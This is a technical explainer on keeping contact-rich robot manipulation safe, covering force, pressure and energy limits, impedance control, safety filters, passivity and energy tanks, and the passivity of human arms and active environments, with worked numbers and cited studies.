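# Passivity, energy tanks and force limits for safe contact-rich robot manipulation

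## Why robots that must touch things need limits on contact rather than avoidance

Contact-rich manipulation covers tasks a robot can complete only by staying in contact with something, such as grinding a weld, pushing a plug into a socket or washing a patient's arm. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as contact-rich when it needs dynamic and sustained contact in which motion and force depend on each other. This definition excludes simple pick-and-place work, where the contact in the gripper stops changing once the grasp has closed, and throwing and catching, where contact lasts only a moment.

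Much of robot safety consists of preventing collisions, but contact-rich tasks require the robot to touch things, so engineers limit what happens during contact instead. Some methods track energy. Passivity is the property that the controlled robot never gives out more energy than it has stored and received, and an energy tank is a running energy budget inside the controller. Other methods use human injury data to cap the robot's speed, or check each command against a force limit while the robot runs. These methods protect against different harms, and a robot can meet the requirements of one while violating those of another.

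### A distance rule forbids the task

A collision-avoidance rule would require a robot washing the forearm of a person in bed to stay at least a distance r from that person. The states that satisfy this rule form the safe set. Washing requires the sponge to touch the skin, at distance zero, so every state in which the robot washes is outside the safe set, and a controller that enforces the rule perfectly will keep the robot hovering above the arm.

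Even with r set to zero, the distance rule prevents washing, because washing needs pressure. *Contact-Aware Safety in Soft Robots Using High-Order Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (Wong, Stölzle and colleagues, 2025) models contact as a spring and damper. While the gap h between robot and obstacle is positive, the force is zero. When h is negative, the force is −kh − cḣ, where k is the stiffness of the contact, c its damping and ḣ the rate at which the gap changes. Steady pressure therefore requires a negative gap, which the distance rule excludes. The rule also prevents a robot from sliding a connector into its socket against friction. An engineer could exempt the sponge and the forearm from the rule, but then nothing would limit how hard the sponge presses on the forearm.

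Alongside the distance rule, Wong and colleagues set a second rule that caps the contact force and allows any gap that keeps the force below that maximum. They tested it only in two-dimensional simulations of a soft robot arm. Rules about position are still common for rigid arms. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists five usual constraints, including joint limits and whole-body collision avoidance, and all five concern posture or position.

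Industrial safety standards already cover both avoiding contact and limiting it. *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes one mode that keeps a protective separation distance between robot and worker, and another, power and force limiting, that permits contact below stated limits. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) includes most of that material but specifies that only a whole application can be validated as collaborative, not a robot by itself. Its scope excludes healthcare, service robots open to the public and household products, so it does not apply to the washing robot, though designers can still use the limits.

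Some runs that count as successes become failures when the test also limits force. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a person on a nursing bed, with soft tissue that deforms and joints that move under load. Each method had 140 runs at touching, pushing or scrubbing the forearm, upper arm or abdomen. A scripted controller, in which a language model picks among prepared motions, completed 102 runs (72.9%). All 102 touched the correct region, but only 79 (56.4% of the 140) also kept peak force under 35 N on the arm and 21 N on the abdomen.

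Pressing lightly did not work either. VoxPoser, a planner that converts an instruction into a map of desirable positions in space, had a median peak force of 1.46 N, against 19.48 N for the scripted controller. None of its successful runs exceeded the force limit, but it completed only 27.9% of runs. On the forearm, it reached the right place in 57 of 60 runs but finished the task in only 20, mostly because its movements were too weak to scrub or push.

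The pass rate depends heavily on where the limit is set. He and colleagues set it at 35% of published pain thresholds. The scripted controller's pass rate falls to 35.0% when the limit is 20% of those thresholds and is 72.1% at the full thresholds. They calibrated the simulated body against a care manikin rather than human tissue, so these percentages are weak evidence about real patients. At every setting they tried, more runs finished the task than finished it safely, though at the loosest setting the difference was a single run. Work on people is at an early stage. Lakshmipathy and Pollard (2026), in *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, recorded clinicians washing human subjects but ran their robot hand on a mannequin, and they judge that current systems still lack the safety and reliability for sustained contact with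 people.

### From joint torques to contact forces

A robot arm's motors produce torques at its joints, while the person or socket it touches receives a force from the end-effector, the hand or tool at the end of the arm. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the end-effector's position with respect to the joint angles. It converts joint velocities into end-effector velocity, and its transpose converts a force at the end-effector into the joint torques that balance it.

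Position control, the classical way to run an industrial arm, answers any deviation from the planned path with a strong correction. That gives accuracy in free air. When a surface lies a little nearer than the plan assumed, the same correction drives the tool into it. Abu-Dakka and Saveriano (2020), in *Variable impedance control and learning*, therefore consider such control unsuitable for interaction, and review the main alternative, impedance control. An impedance controller makes the end-effector behave like a mass on a spring and damper, with the far end of the spring attached to a moving set-point:

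M ẍ = K (x̂ − x) − D ẋ + f

Here x, ẋ and ẍ are the position, velocity and acceleration of the end-effector, x̂ is the set-point, f is the external force, and M, K and D are the mass, stiffness and damping that the designer chooses. When the robot rests against a surface, the velocity and acceleration are zero, and the pressing force is K times the distance from the tool to the set-point beyond the surface. With a stiffness of 500 N/m and a set-point 2 cm below a hard surface, the robot presses with 10 N. A position controller that acts like a spring of 20,000 N/m would make it press with 400 N for the same 2 cm error, if the motors were strong enough.

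Admittance control produces similar behaviour by measuring the contact force, computing how a chosen mass, spring and damper would move under it, and moving the robot that way. Abu-Dakka and Saveriano note that this requires a force sensor but suits the many industrial robots that accept only position or velocity commands.

Softness helps limit contact force, as a force trace from a physical robot in *OmniVIC* (2025) illustrates. Under the baseline controller, the force spiked past its limit and ended the trial. When a vision-language model adjusted the stiffness to the scene, the force stayed within the limit. But an impedance controller sets only the ratio between force and displacement. Whatever chooses the set-point therefore also determines the force, because moving the set-point further into the surface raises the force until the motors reach their maximum.

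### Learned policies and safety filters

In recent systems, a learned policy often makes that choice. This is a controller trained by reinforcement learning or from demonstrations to turn observations into robot commands. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large learned policy that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction as input. He et al. also tested one VLA, π0.5, without training it for bathing. It succeeded in one of 140 runs, but not by touching the right part of the body.

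Policies are slow compared with the low-level controllers beneath them, which commonly run at around 1,000 Hz. The policy in *Wrench-ACT* (2026) outputs a force command at about 50 Hz while the robot's own loop runs at 500 Hz, so the robot repeats each command for about ten cycles. *Imp-ACT* (2026) also runs at 50 Hz, and each prediction covers one second of set-points and stiffness values. *PhaForce* (2026) plans at 6 Hz, and a faster network corrects the plan at 24 Hz. The difference in speed matters most at the moment of touch. Between two plans at 6 Hz, a set-point moving at 0.25 m/s travels about 4 cm. If it moves that far into a hard surface, the 500 N/m spring above adds about 20 N.

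Engineers can place a safety filter in that gap. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a critical review of safety constraints, describes it as a layer that takes a command designed only for the task and changes it as little as possible to satisfy the safety constraints. Many filters use a barrier function, a number computed from the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its border and negative outside. The filter limits how fast this number may fall as it nears zero. For a distance rule, the number could be the current distance minus the minimum distance r; for a force rule, it could be the permitted force minus the current force. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the safety guarantee depends on a reasonably accurate model of the robot and its surroundings. Contact is hard to model because the equations switch abruptly between free motion, impact, sticking and sliding.

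A safety filter can also interfere with the robot's task. According to *VLPSA* (2026), correcting each VLA action separately lets tracking errors accumulate until the robot no longer follows the plan. The paper's filter instead joins a batch of predicted actions into one continuous path and follows it at a faster rate.

### Force, pressure, energy and power

A designer who gives up distance has several quantities to limit in its place.

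- Force tracks the bruising and crushing of tissue under a blunt surface.
- Pressure, which is force divided by contact area, tracks local pain and skin damage under an edge or corner.
- Kinetic energy tracks the severity of a blow, since a body that stops a moving arm has to absorb it.
- Power, the rate at which the robot does work, tracks how quickly a contact can get worse before anything stops it.

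A force of 20 N produces a pressure of 2 N/cm² through a sponge that touches 10 cm² of skin, but 40 N/cm² through a corner that touches 0.5 cm². DGUV (2019), a study from Germany's statutory accident insurers, therefore describes force limits as a test for blunt robot surfaces and pressure limits as a test for semi-sharp ones. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft that went back to committee before publication, gives separate figures for force, pressure and energy. A speed cap is a form of energy limit, because speed determines the kinetic energy of a given mass.

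Some harms do not show up in any of the four quantities. When the methods in the bathing benchmark pushed the forearm, the median run moved the simulated person's joints to the end of their range or slightly past it. A modest force can do that if it acts far enough from the joint.

### Transient and quasi-static, free and trapped

Force limits also depend on how long a contact lasts and whether the person can get away from it. Transient contact is the impact phase, by convention the first half second, in which the force peaks and falls again. Quasi-static contact is the sustained pressing that follows. The 2016 ISO specification distinguishes the two slightly differently, by whether the robot can clamp the body part against something or the body part can recoil. The 2025 draft distinguishes them by how the force changes over time, and its definition of quasi-static contact also refers to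 trapping.

How long a contact lasts is a separate question from whether the body part can escape it. In unconstrained contact, the body part can move away, which relieves the force. In constrained contact, or clamping, the body part is trapped between the robot and something else, so it takes the initial impact and then whatever force the robot keeps applying. Deliberate contact can also be constrained. For example, a person lying on a mattress cannot pull their abdomen away from a robot pressing down on it, even if the robot made contact gently. Scrubbing adds a sideways force along the skin, which the draft classes separately as sliding contact.

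### Stable contact, bounded impact, bounded sustained force

Zhang and colleagues define the physical side of contact safety through force envelopes over time, which bound the size of the force, its rate of change and its impulse (force accumulated over time), with special limits for delicate regions or particular phases of the task. They treat energy and passivity as complements to the envelope. They distinguish physical safety from semantic safety, which concerns whether the robot has picked a sensible and harmless plan. A VLA can correctly decide to wash the forearm gently and still press too hard. They write that in present systems, the compliant controller or filter below the model protects against this.

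This definition covers three distinct guarantees. Stable contact means that the robot and what it touches settle together, without bouncing or oscillating harder and harder, and passivity is used to achieve this. Bounded impact means that the peak force at first touch stays low, which is the purpose of caps on speed and kinetic energy. Bounded sustained force means that the force after impact stays low for as long as the robot keeps pressing, which requires a limit on the force itself.

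Suppose the arm traps a hand against a table. It has an effective mass of 3 kg at the point of contact and arrives at 5 cm/s, so its kinetic energy is less than 4 millijoules and the impact is negligible. Its controller acts as the well-damped 500 N/m spring described earlier, and the contact is stable. But if the policy's set-point lies 20 cm beyond the hand, the robot keeps pressing with 100 N. If the same arm has a 20 N limit on sustained force but arrives at 1 m/s, it hits the hand with 1.5 J, about four hundred times as much energy, before a force controller can react. An arm can also be unstable and chatter against the skin while every force peak stays below the limit. *PaCo-VLA* (2026) builds a passivity check around VLA commands but does not claim that passivity alone solves contact safety, and it adds force monitoring and a recovery routine.

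## Passivity and stable contact

A robot that is stable in free air can become unstable when it grips or leans on something, because contact couples the object's mass, stiffness and friction to the robot's own. In *Interaction Stability*, Hogan illustrates this with a mass m on a spring k and a damper b. An actuator positions the mass by integral action, so its force grows at a rate G per metre of position error. The motion settles only if m is less than bk/G. With b = 10 N·s/m, k = 100 N/m and G = 500 N/(m·s), that limit is 2 kg. A 1 kg mechanism is therefore stable on its own, but when it grips a 1.5 kg metal block, the combined mass is 2.5 kg and it oscillates with growing amplitude. The block has no source of energy, so the controller must be supplying the energy for this growth. Hogan's remedy is to make the robot respond to contact as a passive physical object would.

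### The passivity inequality

Two physical systems exchange energy through a power port, a pair of force and velocity whose product is the power that flows between them. Let F be the force on a system at its port, v the velocity there, and S a storage function, which is a non-negative function of the system's state that counts the energy stored in it. The system is passive if, for every possible force pattern and every time t,

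S(t) − S(0) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ F·v ds

The left side is the gain in stored energy, and the right side is the energy that has entered through the port. The gap between the two sides is the energy lost to friction, which serves as a margin, as Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*. The inequality allows a system to give back the energy it held at the start, so a compressed spring is passive. A motor with an unlimited power supply is passive only if its controller restricts it.

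### Two ports on a robot arm

For a robot arm, the inequality follows from the equation of motion. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, start from

M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) q̇ + D(q) q̇ + ∂U/∂q = τ

where q holds the joint angles and τ the joint torques. M and D now stand for the arm's own inertia and friction rather than values a designer picks, C collects the Coriolis and centrifugal terms, and U is the potential energy from gravity and any springs. The mechanical energy is E = ½ q̇ᵀM q̇ + U. Its time derivative is

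Ė = q̇ᵀM q̈ + ½ q̇ᵀṀ q̇ + q̇ᵀ ∂U/∂q

Substituting for M q̈ from the equation of motion cancels the potential term and leaves

Ė = q̇ᵀτ − q̇ᵀD q̇ + ½ q̇ᵀ(Ṁ − 2C) q̇

The last term is zero because Coriolis and centrifugal forces redistribute energy among the joints without adding any. Friction can only remove energy, so Ė ≤ q̇ᵀτ, and the bare arm is passive.

The torque τ has two origins. The motors contribute τ_c, and a contact force F at the end-effector contributes JᵀF, where J is the Jacobian. With ẋ = J q̇ for the end-effector velocity, the power balance becomes

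Ė = q̇ᵀτ_c + ẋᵀF − q̇ᵀD q̇

The first term is power through the actuator port and the second is power through the environment port. A person touching the robot has access only to the environment port, and the equation allows energy supplied by the motors to come out there. The design goal is therefore stricter than passivity of the bare arm. Zanella and colleagues add the energy held in the controller to E and require that this total never rise faster than ẋᵀF.

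The impedance controller introduced earlier meets this goal if its settings stay fixed. In one dimension, it stores the kinetic energy ½Mẋ² and the energy ½K(x̂ − x)² of its virtual spring. The same calculation gives

Ṡ = fẋ − Dẋ² + K(x̂ − x) · dx̂/dt

When the set-point is fixed, the last term is zero and the robot is passive at the contact. When a policy moves the set-point, the term equals the spring force times the set-point's speed. If the spring pulls with 10 N and the policy moves the set-point further ahead at 0.25 m/s, the controller supplies 2.5 W. Some of that power does useful work in the task, so engineers budget this energy instead of forbidding it.

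### Why two passive systems stay stable together

While a robot and an object touch, they share the velocity v at the point of contact. If the object pushes on the robot with force F, the robot pushes on the object with −F. When both are passive, their stored energies satisfy

Ṡ_robot ≤ F·v and Ṡ_object ≤ −F·v

and the sum of the two energies cannot rise. Whatever energy the pair holds at first touch is the most it will ever hold, unless something else adds to it. If the total has its minimum at a resting position, the motion stays near that position, and with some friction it dies away. This is the reasoning behind coupled stability, which Hogan's impedance control of 1985 made practical and which Colgate and Hogan (1988), in *Robust control of dynamically interacting systems*, developed for robots in contact.

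The proof does not require a model of the object. It holds for a sponge, a steel plate or a heavy door, as long as the object is passive, and for nonlinear as well as linear systems. The robot and object together are also passive, so the proof extends to a robot holding a tool that touches a workpiece. Zanella and colleagues add that a robot can stay stable even with an object that generates some energy, as long as the robot's friction dissipates more than the object supplies.

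Passivity is a stronger requirement than stability. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Passivity of Velocity-Sourced Impedance Control* (Tosun and Patoglu, 2019) lists the conditions for a linear one-port system to be passive. The system must be stable by itself, and the ratio of force to velocity must have a non-negative real part at every frequency (a further condition covers borderline cases). In Hogan's example, the real part is b − G/ω², where ω is the frequency in rad/s. With the numbers above, it is negative below about 7 rad/s (1.1 Hz). Oscillations below that frequency draw energy from the controller, and adding mass slows the oscillation into that range.

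### The converse argument

In *Energy in Robotics*, Folkertsma and Stramigioli (2017) prove that the block of metal is one case of a general result: for every non-passive robot, there is a passive environment that makes the pair unstable. If a robot is not passive, there is no limit to the energy that a suitable pattern of forces can draw from it. Folkertsma and Stramigioli construct an environment that applies such a pattern, using an energy store connected to the robot through a lossless transformer. The transformer's ratio varies over time so that its output follows the pattern. This environment is passive because it creates no energy, but it absorbs all the energy that leaves the robot, and the energy in its store grows without limit. The store needs some initial energy in case the pattern requires it to supply energy before it has received any.

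Such a transformer would have to follow a schedule worked out in advance for one particular robot. Folkertsma and Stramigioli concede that this environment may never occur in practice, but note that a second controlled robot could behave this way. The theorem proves that a dangerous partner exists, but not how common such partners are.

Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*, describe the outcome of this construction as only "some sort of instability", and prove a sharper result for a narrower class of robots. Colgate and Hogan had proved the converse for linear time-invariant systems with one input and one output. Khong and van der Schaft allow several inputs and outputs, and an added linear part that may vary over time if it is passive. They call a system output strictly passive when it dissipates at least a fixed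 multiple of its squared output, as an arm with viscous friction does. They prove that a single limit on how much the coupled system amplifies disturbances can hold for every output strictly passive environment only if the robot is also output strictly passive. *Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2019) shows that, without requiring a common limit, every such pairing is stable if and only if the robot is passive.

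### "Passivity as a must", and its price

These results led to a claim that its proponents call "passivity as a must". They argue that a designer cannot know everything a robot will touch, that most objects are passive, and that only a passive robot is stable with all passive objects. Khong and van der Schaft conclude that the only way to guarantee stability with an unknown passive environment is to make the robot output strictly passive at the contact.

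The argument for passivity assumes that a robot must be stable in contact with all passive environments. A robot that washes forearms meets only a limited range of masses and stiffnesses, and it can be stable across that range without being passive. Tosun and Patoglu note that non-passive controllers can also be stable for series elastic actuators, in which a motor drives the joint through a physical spring, and that requiring passivity restricts the controller gains and degrades performance. Earlier work had shown that, under the control scheme they study, a passive joint cannot behave like a spring stiffer than its physical spring.

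In a small experiment, requiring passivity reduced the benefit of tuning a robot's controller. Lahr, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *A hybrid model-based evolutionary optimization with passive boundaries for physical human-robot interaction*, used a genetic algorithm to tune the stiffness and damping of a one-joint robot for wrist rehabilitation. Three subjects each made 50 movements while the algorithm searched freely and 50 more while it could choose only passive settings. With untuned settings, the typical torque between hand and robot was 0.15 N·m. The free search reduced it to 0.09 N·m and shortened the movements by about 7%, but it tried a few unstable settings with one subject. The passive search avoided unstable settings but reduced the torque only to 0.12 N·m, with movement times about the same as before tuning. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only three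 subjects and results varied widely between trials. The passivity boundary also came from a linear model that omits friction, gear backlash and sampling.

Califano, Stramigioli and colleagues question the claim, although they work in the field that produced it. Passivity takes no account of how well the robot performs its task, and some tasks, such as walking, need a continuous supply of energy. They also reject the common statement that passivity is necessary for safety. Passivity is not sufficient for safety either. The arm that traps a hand in the earlier example is passive, but its virtual spring, stretched by 20 cm, stores 10 J. If the hand slips free, a 3 kg arm with just enough damping to avoid overshoot will still reach about 0.95 m/s. This motion satisfies the passivity inequality because the energy was in the spring from the start.

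### Energy from sampling

Even a controller that exactly imitates a passive spring in theory can create energy when it runs on a computer. The computer reads the position once every T seconds and holds the force constant until the next reading. As the virtual spring compresses, the held force is slightly too low because it was calculated for an earlier, shallower position. As the spring extends, the held force is slightly too high, so the robot pushes the object away with more energy than it absorbed during compression.

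Weir and Colgate, in *Stability of Haptic Displays*, estimate the size of this leak. Haptic displays are motorised handles that let a user feel simulated objects, and the standard test is a virtual wall, a spring and damper that act only when the handle is inside the wall. At speed v the handle moves a distance vT between readings, and the error in the spring's energy is ½K(vT)². Over the same interval, physical friction with damping coefficient b removes bv²T. Friction covers the leak if

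½K(vT)² ≤ bv²T, or K ≤ 2b/T

Colgate and Schenkel derived the full condition in 1997, including a virtual damper B that works from the difference between successive position readings:

b > KT/2 + |B|

The damping b must come from the mechanism itself. Virtual damping makes the requirement harder to meet because the computer's velocity estimate is also out of date. Roberts, Moore and Colgate later fixed a gap in the original proof in *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound*. The condition is necessary and sufficient for a spring that both pushes and pulls, and sufficient for a wall that only pushes. The model has a single axis and omits noise and motor dynamics, so the formula gives only a rough estimate for a whole arm.

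For a wall with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and no virtual damping, a loop running at 1,000 Hz needs more than 0.5 N·s/m of physical damping, and one running at 50 Hz needs more than 10 N·s/m. A mechanism with 5 N·s/m of physical damping can simulate a spring of up to 10,000 N/m at 1,000 Hz, but only 500 N/m at 50 Hz. Slow sampling also delays the detection of contact. A tip approaching at 0.25 m/s can be 5 mm inside the wall before a 50 Hz loop detects it, and the force then jumps to 5 N in one step. Weir and Colgate describe how such a jump pushes the handle back out of the wall, where the force persists until the next reading, and how the cycle can repeat as a steady vibration. Users notice even small vibrations because human touch is very sensitive between 100 Hz and 1,000 Hz.

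Position sensors with coarse steps can also make the virtual wall add energy, since the handle can move by one step Δ without changing the reading. Dry friction f_c in the mechanism dissipates this energy if the wall stiffness K ≤ 2f_c/Δ. In one set of measurements that Weir and Colgate report, the stiffness limit from sampling was almost a hundred times lower than this one, so sampling determined the maximum wall stiffness.

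The stiffness limit depends on the rate of the loop that turns measured position into force. When a 50 Hz policy sends set-points to an impedance controller running at 1,000 Hz, the controller still computes the spring force every millisecond, so T = 1 ms. A policy that outputs forces directly, as *Wrench-ACT* does, closes part of the loop at its own rate. If a 50 Hz policy of this kind has learned to push back harder the further the robot is displaced, that learned stiffness is subject to roughly the 50 Hz limit. The formula does not strictly apply, because a neural network is not a linear spring.

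### Energy from delay

Delay creates energy in the same way. A spring whose force arrives d seconds late produces a force of approximately −Kx + Kdẋ, and the second term pushes in the direction of motion, like a damper with a negative coefficient. A held sample is on average half a period old, which accounts for the KT/2 in the wall condition. If the force is delayed by an additional n whole periods, a pure spring requires b > (2n + 1)KT/2, as Roberts and colleagues show. For the 1,000 N/m wall at 1,000 Hz, a delay of five periods, or 5 ms, raises the necessary damping from 0.5 to 5.5 N·s/m. *Safety and Guaranteed Stability Through Embedded Energy-Aware Actuators* reports that computation and communication delays can easily cause a loss of passivity. Links between distant machines need separate methods.

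### Energy from changing stiffness

A controller with no delay and perfect sampling still creates energy if it stiffens its virtual spring while the spring is deflected. Place the set-point at zero, so that x is the deflection, and let the stiffness K vary with time. The stored energy is

S = ½Mẋ² + ½K(t)x²

Differentiating the spring's part now gives two terms, Kx·ẋ and ½(dK/dt)·x². The first cancels against the work of the spring force on the mass, as before, and the balance becomes

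Ṡ = fẋ − Dẋ² + ½(dK/dt)·x²

The new term adds energy when K rises, whether the spring is stretched or compressed, and removes energy when K falls. This power comes from neither the environment nor the motion.

Suppose the controller raises the stiffness from 300 to 1,000 N/m while the deflection is 3 cm. The spring's energy goes from 0.135 J to 0.45 J, so the change adds ½ × 700 × 0.03² = 0.315 J, although nothing has moved. If the controller then returns to 300 N/m as the arm passes through zero deflection, it recovers none of this energy, because at that moment the spring holds nothing. The arm swings further out on the softer spring, and the next rise in stiffness adds more. Without friction, each peak is 1.83 times as far out as the one before:

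| Peak | Deflection | Energy before the rise | Energy added | Energy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 cm | 0.135 J | 0.315 J | 0.45 J |
| 2 | 5.5 cm | 0.45 J | 1.05 J | 1.5 J |
| 3 | 10.0 cm | 1.5 J | 3.5 J | 5.0 J |
| 4 | 18.3 cm | 5.0 J | 11.7 J | 16.7 J |

For a 3 kg arm on this schedule, about 16 N·s/m of damping is enough to stop the growth, and tuning the arm not to overshoot at 300 N/m would already require 60 N·s/m. But damping does not restore the passivity inequality for this storage function. The arm is momentarily still at each peak, so the damper removes no energy while the increase in stiffness adds 0.315 J, and that energy is available to push whatever the arm is touching.

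Learned policies can easily introduce this term. A policy that sets stiffness, as *Imp-ACT* does, may stiffen the arm when a plug jams, while the spring is deflected. Changing the stiffness only at zero deflection would avoid the problem, but an impedance-controlled robot must keep its spring deflected to press on a surface.

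## Whether people and environments can be assumed passive

The stability proof for two systems in contact requires both to be passive. A sponge is passive, but a person has muscles and a conveyor has a motor, so assuming they are passive requires evidence. Tosun and Patoglu state the usual assumption about people, that a person does not intentionally generate energy to destabilise the robot. But the passivity inequality does not account for intent, and someone who pushes a robot's handle across a table does work on it whatever their intention.

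### Evidence from relaxed arms

The main support for the assumption comes from Hogan (1989), who concluded in *Controlling impedance at the man/machine interface* that the human arm responds to contact like a passive object even though nerves continually adjust its muscles. According to Dyck (2013) in *Measuring the Dynamic Impedance of the Human Arm*, Hogan used data from Mussa-Ivaldi and colleagues, who used a robot to displace the hands of relaxed people in a horizontal plane and measured the restoring forces. In a plane, stiffness is a two-by-two matrix. If its two off-diagonal entries are equal, the arm acts as a spring and returns only the energy it has stored. If they differ, the arm supplies energy when the hand moves around a closed loop in one direction and absorbs energy when it moves in the other. The energy per loop equals the difference times the enclosed area, which is about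 6 mJ for a difference of 20 N/m and a circle of 1 cm radius. Hogan found that the difference was negligible.

His test left out the arm's mass and damping, and it applied only to people who were trying not to intervene. Dyck repeated it with a model that included both. Six people aged 23 to 38 each rested a forearm on a planar rehabilitation robot, with the elbow in a sling. They relaxed while the robot moved the hand within a 2 cm circle at frequencies up to 3 Hz. The model typically explained over 97% of the variation in force, and all six arms were passive.

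### Excess and shortage of passivity

A partner can be more than just passive, or can fall short by a measurable amount. Let F be the force the robot exerts on its partner, v their shared velocity, and S_p the energy stored in the partner. Engineers look for the largest number δ for which

S_p(t) − S_p(0) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ F·v ds − δ ∫₀ᵗ |v|² ds

at all times. A positive δ is the partner's excess of passivity. If the inequality holds only for negative δ, then λ = −δ is its shortage of passivity. Both have the units of damping, so a partner with an excess of 5 N·s/m absorbs at least as much energy as a damper of that size.

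Suppose the robot has damping b at the contact. The two power balances are

Ṡ_robot ≤ −F·v − b|v|² and Ṡ_p ≤ F·v − δ|v|²

and their sum is

Ṡ_robot + Ṡ_p ≤ −(b + δ)|v|²

With an active partner, the right side becomes −(b − λ)|v|², so the total energy cannot grow as long as the robot's damping b is at least the partner's shortage λ. Conversely, a relaxed arm with an excess of 5 N·s/m can absorb the energy that a slightly non-passive robot produces.

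Dyck's relaxed participants had an excess of 4.3 to 7.2 N·s/m. Jazayeri, Dyck and Tavakoli, in *Stability Analysis of Teleoperation Systems under Strictly Passive and Non-passive Operator*, measured 10.8 N·s/m in one relaxed man. Part of the difference may come from the method, because Dyck took the worst case over all frequencies and directions of a fitted model, whereas Jazayeri and colleagues used the energy in the recorded movements.

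### People who hold still or move on purpose

The result reversed when Dyck asked the same six people to hold a position. Each tried to keep their hand on an on-screen target while the robot pushed in 2 N steps, in random directions and at random times. All six arms gave out more energy than they absorbed, with average shortages between 6.5 and 15.4 N·s/m. Jazayeri and colleagues asked their participant to follow a target that jumped 5 mm away and back, and measured a shortage of 27.2 N·s/m.

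A person trying to hold still can supply energy because they react late to a push. For about 150 ms, before the person reacts, the robot displaces the arm and the arm absorbs energy. The person then moves the hand back to the target against the robot's force, which can supply more energy than the arm absorbed. When Dyck raised the push to 8 N for one participant, the hand moved away faster and absorbed more energy than it supplied on the return, so the same task became passive. Three participants also resisted a continuously varying force, and their arms absorbed energy overall. Dyck attributes this to the participants tensing opposing muscles because the force changed direction before they could respond.

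Modelling feedback through the nerves as a delayed spring gives a rough estimate of how much damping it removes. For a stiffness K and a delay d, the feedback contributes a damping coefficient of −K sin(ωd)/ω at angular frequency ω. For K = 100 N/m and a movement at 1 Hz, a fast reflex with a delay of 40 ms removes 4 N·s/m, which the damping of muscle and skin may well offset. A deliberate reaction after 150 ms removes 13 N·s/m, similar to the shortages Dyck measured. At 3 Hz, the same reaction removes less than 2 N·s/m.

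Dyck writes the force of the hand as F* − Z_h x, where Z_h is the arm's own impedance, x the displacement and F* the voluntary force. If F* is independent of x, it is an outside disturbance and does not change the stability of the coupled person and robot. When the person corrects errors, F* depends on x and becomes part of the feedback loop. A steady push of 10 N on a free-moving robot with 20 N·s/m of damping brings it to 0.5 m/s, where the damper absorbs all the power the person supplies. No finite shortage of passivity can describe such a push, because the ratio of force to velocity grows without bound as the motion slows. Dyck's figures therefore describe particular recordings, and a person doing something else could exceed them.

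Requiring the person to be passive would exclude tasks in which the person directs the robot by pushing. *Constraint-Aware Intent Estimation for Dynamic Human-Robot Object Co-Manipulation* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a controller for carrying an object together with a person, who steers by pushing. The controller estimates where the person wants to go and helps only when confidence in the estimate is high. Otherwise it only compensates for gravity.

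### Direction, frequency and grip

A robot could use less damping if its controller accounted for how much energy the user's arm can absorb. Zhou, Paik and Atashzar (2023), in *Upper-limb Geometric MyoPassivity Map for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, mapped this capacity in five healthy people. Each held the handle of a planar robot that moved the hand back and forth in eight directions, for 10 seconds in each, at 1 Hz and at 3 Hz. Electrodes on the forearm measured muscle activity, and a display helped participants either stay relaxed or tense their muscles to 40% of their maximum. Zhou and colleagues divided the energy that the arm absorbed in the last five seconds by the integral of squared velocity. Over whole cycles, a mass or a spring returns all the energy it takes in, so this ratio isolates the arm's effective damping.

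The excess was larger at 1 Hz than at 3 Hz in every direction and for every participant. Tensing the muscles raised it in nearly all directions, sometimes to twice the relaxed value, and the effect was stronger at 1 Hz. The differences were statistically significant, but the tests treated eight directions from each of five people as forty independent values, which overstates the strength of the evidence. Participants were also told to avoid voluntary movement, so the map does not show how far the excess falls when someone starts to steer.

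Gallagher, Gao and Ueda warn that people tend to stiffen their arms to steady a machine, and that this can make the pair less stable. This can happen even though a stiff arm can absorb more energy per cycle, because stiffness also raises the frequency at which arm and robot oscillate together. If the robot has a shortage of passivity at higher frequencies, as sensor and motor lag can cause, it may be stable with a soft arm but oscillate with a stiff one.

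An arm that stiffens while displaced adds energy, just as a variable-stiffness controller does. Hogan's preliminary experiments suggested that people can change their arm's impedance only at a limited speed, which would limit how often they could add energy this way.

Relying on a person's excess passivity is risky because it can disappear as quickly as the person can react. A robot with a shortage of 4 N·s/m would be stable with each of Dyck's relaxed participants, but it would lose that protection when the person let go or began to correct its position. Using the excess safely requires an estimate that tracks the person's state. Oliver, Paik and colleagues note in *The MyoPassivity Puzzle* that earlier work computed the excess offline, while a controller needs an instantaneous value. They study how muscle fatigue affects the excess.

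### Conveyors, doors, other robots and animals

A motor can make an ordinary surface active. Friction from a stationary surface opposes the robot's sliding, so the surface can only remove energy. A conveyor belt, however, drags the robot along, and friction between many materials falls as they slide faster. If the robot moves slightly with the belt, the sliding slows, friction rises and the belt pushes harder in the direction of the robot's motion. If friction drops from 5 N to 4 N as the sliding speed rises from 0.1 to 0.2 m/s, the belt has a passivity shortage of 10 N·s/m near those speeds. A robot with less damping than that will repeatedly stick and slip, driven by energy from the belt's motor. The constant part of the friction only shifts the robot's position, by 1 cm for a 5 N force on a 500 N/m impedance controller.

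A door with a spring closer is passive, because its spring holds only the energy someone stored by opening the door. A motorised door may follow its closing schedule almost regardless of what is in its way. If it moves 5 cm into a robot with a stiffness of 500 N/m, it stores 0.6 J in the robot's virtual spring and the force reaches 25 N. The force limit of the door's drive then determines how much further it can push.

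A second robot is passive only if its controller makes it so. If two arms hold a tray and delay leaves one short of passivity, the other needs enough damping to make up for it, but if the arms come from different manufacturers, neither manufacturer may know the other's figures for shortage and damping. Tao and Tavakoli (2014), in *Multilateral Haptic System Stability Analysis*, examine systems that connect several people and environments, where assuming that all of them are passive can be inaccurate or too conservative.

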